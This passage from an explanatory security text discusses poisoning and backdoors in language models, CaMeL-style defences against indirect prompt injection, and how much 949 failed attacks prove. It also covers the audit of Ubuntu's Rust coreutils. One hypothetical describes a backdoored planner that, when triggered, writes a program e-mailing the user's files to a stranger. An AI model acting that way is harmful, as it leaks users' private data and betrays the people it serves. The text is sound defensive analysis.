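The guarantee is probably pessimistic, however. It assumes that one bad document is enough to corrupt a model, whereas 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To change the 170-to-60 vote, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 56 of the 230 models. If each took about 250 documents, that would require at least 56 × 250 = 14,000 documents. But that estimate comes from experiments with one kind of attack, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

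A developer could still use voting for smaller decisions around a language model, such as whether an agent's proposed action needs a person's approval. This would not remove a backdoor in the language model itself, so the surrounding software has to limit what the model can do. In CaMeL, for instance, a planner with a backdoor could, when triggered, write a program that e-mails the user's files to a stranger, but the interpreter's policies could block the e-mail.

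## Judging a claim that a class of attack is gone

The owners of the model site will probably buy some of their defences. Suppose a company offers them a loader that is "immune to malicious models" and an agent that "resists prompt injection". Both phrases are too vague to check. A reviewer can make them precise by asking five questions in order:

1. What exactly does the claim exclude, and for which attacker?
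2. What has to be correct for that to hold?
3. Does every path enforce the rule, including old formats and optional settings?
4. What happens when a check fails?
5. How did anyone test the claim, and against whom?

The seller should answer question 1 with a safety property, such as "loading a file never calls a function that the file chose". They should also describe the attacker, who might control every byte of an upload but not the site's own code. An answer like "no file can take over the server" is too broad, because attackers can switch to another method, as they did when they moved from macros to disk images and shortcuts.

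The answer to question 2 should list the parts of the trusted base, ideally with the size of each part and the names of its reviewers. If the list includes a language model that has to behave well, the seller is offering only a probability that the attack will fail, not a guarantee.

To answer question 3, the reviewer can find every place where the software performs the risky operation and trace how data gets there. A reviewer who started from the normal entry point would have missed the older file format that Keras's safe mode ignored.

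On question 4, Kern describes three things a program can do when a safety check fails. It can stop completely, which is simple but would let one bad upload take all the site's models offline. It can abandon only the current request, which suits a server. Or it can return an error to the code that called it, which works only if that code handles the error. The worst outcome is that the program continues as if the check had passed, or falls back to an unsafe format.

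### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The property holds for every input the proof covers | Whether the proof's assumptions match the real system |
| Type check | All the code that the compiler checked follows the rule | Exempt code, loopholes in the language and mistakes inside the safe abstractions |
| Audit | Skilled people examined one version and found certain flaws | Parts outside the audit, later changes and anything they missed |
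| Count of reported flaws | How many flaws people found and chose to report | How hard anyone looked |
| Benchmark score | How often a particular set of attacks worked | Attacks outside the set |

A proof and a type check cover all possible runs of a program, while the other three depend on what somebody tried. Kern quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A proof can still mislead a buyer if it covers a narrower property than the one advertised. For instance, a proof that a loader never corrupts memory doesn't show that the loader never calls a function named in the file.

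The best case often combines several kinds of evidence. Google's record on SQL injection is convincing because the type check gives a reason to expect few flaws, and a decade without reports suggests that the reasoning is right. A low count without such a reason could just mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

### What 949 failed attacks show

In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks on each model succeeded against multi-CaMeL. It is tempting to read this as a success rate of zero. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

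(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 949 failed attacks, this upper limit is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 949 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 3 million failed attacks to bring the limit down to one in a million.

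The same formula gives about 3.6% for PickleBall, which blocked all 84 of its malicious files.

Even these limits are too optimistic. AgentDojo combines a few dozen attackers' goals with many users' tasks, so many of its attacks resemble each other and the tests aren't independent. More importantly, the formula assumes that real attacks come from the same population as the tests. A detector that catches every hostile instruction in English but none in Welsh could pass a million tests in English, and an attacker could still get past it with one sentence of Welsh. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed in a similar way.

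For a detector, the benchmark score is nearly all the evidence. Multi-CaMeL's structure also supports its security claim, because its planners never read tool output, and the 949 tests mainly check that the code matches the described design.

### The 44 flaws in Ubuntu's Rust tools

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has provided an unusually detailed example of what remains after a class of attack is gone. In March 2025 it announced a plan to replace Ubuntu's coreutils, the basic commands for jobs such as copying and deleting files. The existing commands came from the GNU project and were written in C, while the new ones, called uutils, are written in Rust. According to *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026), a Russian news report, the main aim was to rule out memory errors, although Canonical didn't consider the GNU tools unsafe.

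Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Canonical's own account, explains that the company hired the security firm Zellic because an internal review had raised serious concerns. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Zellic examined the most sensitive tools and then the rest, and reported 113 issues. In the first round, it rated 7 of its 73 findings critical and 11 high, according to the summary in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026). In April, Canonical disclosed 44 of the 113 issues as vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly recorded flaws.

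Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reproduces the descriptions of all 44. Sorted by main cause, they look like this, though a few could go in more than one group:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Race between two steps | 12 | `install` could overwrite a file of an attacker's choice |
| Other wrong behaviour or output | 12 | `kill -1` could end every process it was able to reach |
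| Mistake about a path or link | 6 | `rm` refused to delete `.` but accepted `./`, which means the same folder |
| Wrong permissions or privileges | 6 | `nohup` saved output where other users could read it |
| Mishandled text encoding | 5 | `comm` silently changed bytes that weren't valid Unicode text |
| Hidden error | 3 | `chmod` could report success after failing on some files |
| Memory corruption | 0 | None |

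The races work because Linux looks up a file's name again each time a program uses it. The `install` command deleted the old file at its destination and then created a new one with the same name. In between, an attacker with access to that folder could create a link with that name, pointing to the system's password file. If an administrator was running `install`, the command would follow the link and overwrite the password file. The fix is to have the operating system create the file only if nothing with that name exists, which leaves no gap between checking the name and creating the file.

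Rust's compiler can't detect this mistake, since the program uses its own memory correctly. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, which sorts the flaws in a similar way, argues that Rust's standard library even encourages it. The library's most convenient functions take a file's name, while C programmers more often open a file or folder once and reuse the handle, which still refers to the same file or folder even if someone changes the name.

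A safe abstraction could rule out many of these races too, by giving programmers handles and no way to act on a name twice. The uutils developers had written a module along these lines, but one of the 44 flaws was that it worked only on Linux, so the same commands ran unprotected on macOS and FreeBSD. Asking question 3 is meant to reveal this kind of gap. Asking question 4 would have revealed a flaw in `mkfifo`, which creates a special kind of file. If the name was already taken, the command failed to create the file but still changed the permissions of the existing one, which could expose a private key.

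The most serious flaw, in corrode's view, let an attacker run code as the administrator without any memory error. The `chroot` command confines a program to one folder, which the program then sees as the whole file system. The Rust version looked up a user's name after entering the folder, while it still had full privileges. The lookup could load program libraries from inside the folder, so an attacker who could write there could supply a malicious one. GNU's version looks up the name before entering the folder. Memory corruption often lets attackers run their own code, so a buyer who heard only that uutils was "memory-safe" might have assumed that this couldn't happen.

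### Whether the Rust tools are safer

The corrode article lists nine memory errors that GNU's developers fixed between 2021 and 2026, including buffer overflows in `pwd` and `tail`, and reports none in uutils over a comparable period, so the 44 flaws don't show that the switch was a mistake. The article also warns that finding no memory errors in an audit doesn't prove there are none. The trusted base includes Rust's standard library, where Microsoft's FORGE Lab later found several memory errors.

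Comparing CVE counts would be misleading here, as with other Rust and C programs. corrode gives a CVE number for only one of the nine GNU errors, while uutils received 44 CVE numbers at once after a paid search for vulnerabilities.

The audit's scope also mattered. A reader who commented on Canonical's post quoted the audit report as saying that build pipelines and packaging "were not evaluated". In November 2026 the project disclosed a critical flaw in its build process (severity 9.9 out of 10). OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust. Уязвимость в uutils* (2026) explains that the process copied translated messages into Rust source code between the marks `r#"` and `"#`. A translator could put `"#` in a message to end the text early, and the compiler would treat the rest as code. This is the same quotation-mark trick as in the photo site's search box, even though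 this program is memory-safe. The developers had already fixed the flaw in the previous version.

### Two claims, rewritten

For the loader, suppose the seller uses Hugging Face's safetensors library and has removed every other format. "This model file is safe to load" then becomes:

"Whatever bytes the file contains, this loader will either reject it or return arrays of numbers, and will never call a function specified in the file."

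This claim holds if the loader, its JSON parser, its Python bindings and the Rust compiler are all correct. The seller has to name the loader's version, because another loader may skip the checks. The claim also covers only the weights, whose numbers may still contain a backdoor. A chat template or Python file in the same repository needs its own claim. Even this narrow claim is false if the seller's product opens a pickle whenever safetensors fails.

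The agent needs more work. Peters-Gill and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, where the user supplies the hostile instructions, from indirect injection, where they arrive in data that the agent reads. An agent like CaMeL addresses only the indirect kind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, but that describes a benchmark, and the site's owners need a property. For an agent that handles e-mail, "this agent resists prompt injection" could become:

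"Whatever a stranger's e-mail contains, the agent will not send a file to anyone outside the file's list of permitted readers unless the user approves."

The trusted base for this claim includes the interpreter, the labels and the policy of every tool that can send data out. The claim is useful because neither language model has to be trusted. The agent may still show the user a false summary, pay a false bill or reveal a fact about a file through the pattern of its actions. Any test results the seller mentions belong in a separate sentence, such as "none of 949 attacks succeeded, and the attackers did not adapt to the design".

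A detector supports no statement of the first kind. Its seller can report only how often it caught certain attacks on a certain date.

### Whether to prevent or repair

Even if the claim is well supported, the design may take more work than it is worth. David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, argued for prevention at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) reports him as saying that defenders had relied on serious flaws being rare and expensive to find, and that because of AI they no longer are. Attackers still have some time to exploit a flaw even when companies patch faster, so Weston wants companies to spend the time that AI saves their engineers on memory-safe languages and mathematical proofs.

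The article cites Android's Rust code as evidence but leaves out the one memory flaw that Google found in it. The omission hardly affects the argument, but it shows how easily a report of almost no flaws can become a claim that there are none.

Prevention also lets product teams share costs. Kern points out that one small team's libraries can serve hundreds of applications, whereas each product team has to pay for its own testing and repairs. Lord and colleagues expect prevention to be cheaper for software makers in the long run, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that some classes take much more effort to eliminate than others. Rewriting an operating system's tools takes years, for example, while refusing a file format may take an afternoon.

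The case for repair starts with the fact that a rewrite discards decades of small fixes along with the old bugs, and its developers have to rediscover many of those fixes. The last of Ubuntu's Rust commands arrived in August 2026, 17 months after the announcement. Canonical had kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April release because of race conditions in the Rust versions, and *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* (Rudra, 2026) reports that version 26.10 replaced them. Scripts all over the system depended on small details of how the old commands behaved. By November, uutils, the Rust rewrite, passed 684 of the 718 tests in GNU's own collection, about 95%.

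AI makes it cheaper both to repair flaws and to rewrite the program, so the choice between them depends on the costs AI doesn't reduce. Suppose people find 50 memory flaws a year in an old program. Each costs $20,000 to repair and costs customers another $10,000 in time and in damage before they install the update. That comes to $1.5 million a year, so a $6 million rewrite would pay for itself in four years. Now suppose AI finds 200 flaws a year and cuts the cost of a repair to $5,000, but customers' costs per flaw stay the same. The yearly total rises to $3 million, and the $6 million rewrite would pay for itself in two years.

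These figures are invented, and one more assumption could reverse the result. If the program contains only 200 flaws and nobody adds more, AI will find them all in the first year for $3 million, half the price of the rewrite. AI could also make the rewrite much cheaper, or make it unnecessary by proving the old code safe.

AI has done least to reduce the burden on customers, who aren't protected by a patch until it reaches their computers. The uutils flaws give some evidence that this burden matters. Funk, who contributes to the rival GNU tools, reported on 1 May that three of the disclosed flaws were still present in a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04. In December, Debian's *rust coreutils*, a page that tracks security fixes in another version of Linux, showed all 44 flaws fixed in Debian's development branches but not in the two older releases it lists. Debian hadn't issued security advisories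 for them, perhaps because it considered them minor.

Prevention therefore makes most sense for new code and for old code that changes often, because developers keep adding flaws to both. Repair suits old code that rarely changes and has already had years of scrutiny. GNU coreutils is close to the hardest case for a rewrite, because its developers have been fixing it for decades and many scripts depend on its quirks. Rewriting a year-old agent framework that changes every week would discard few past fixes.
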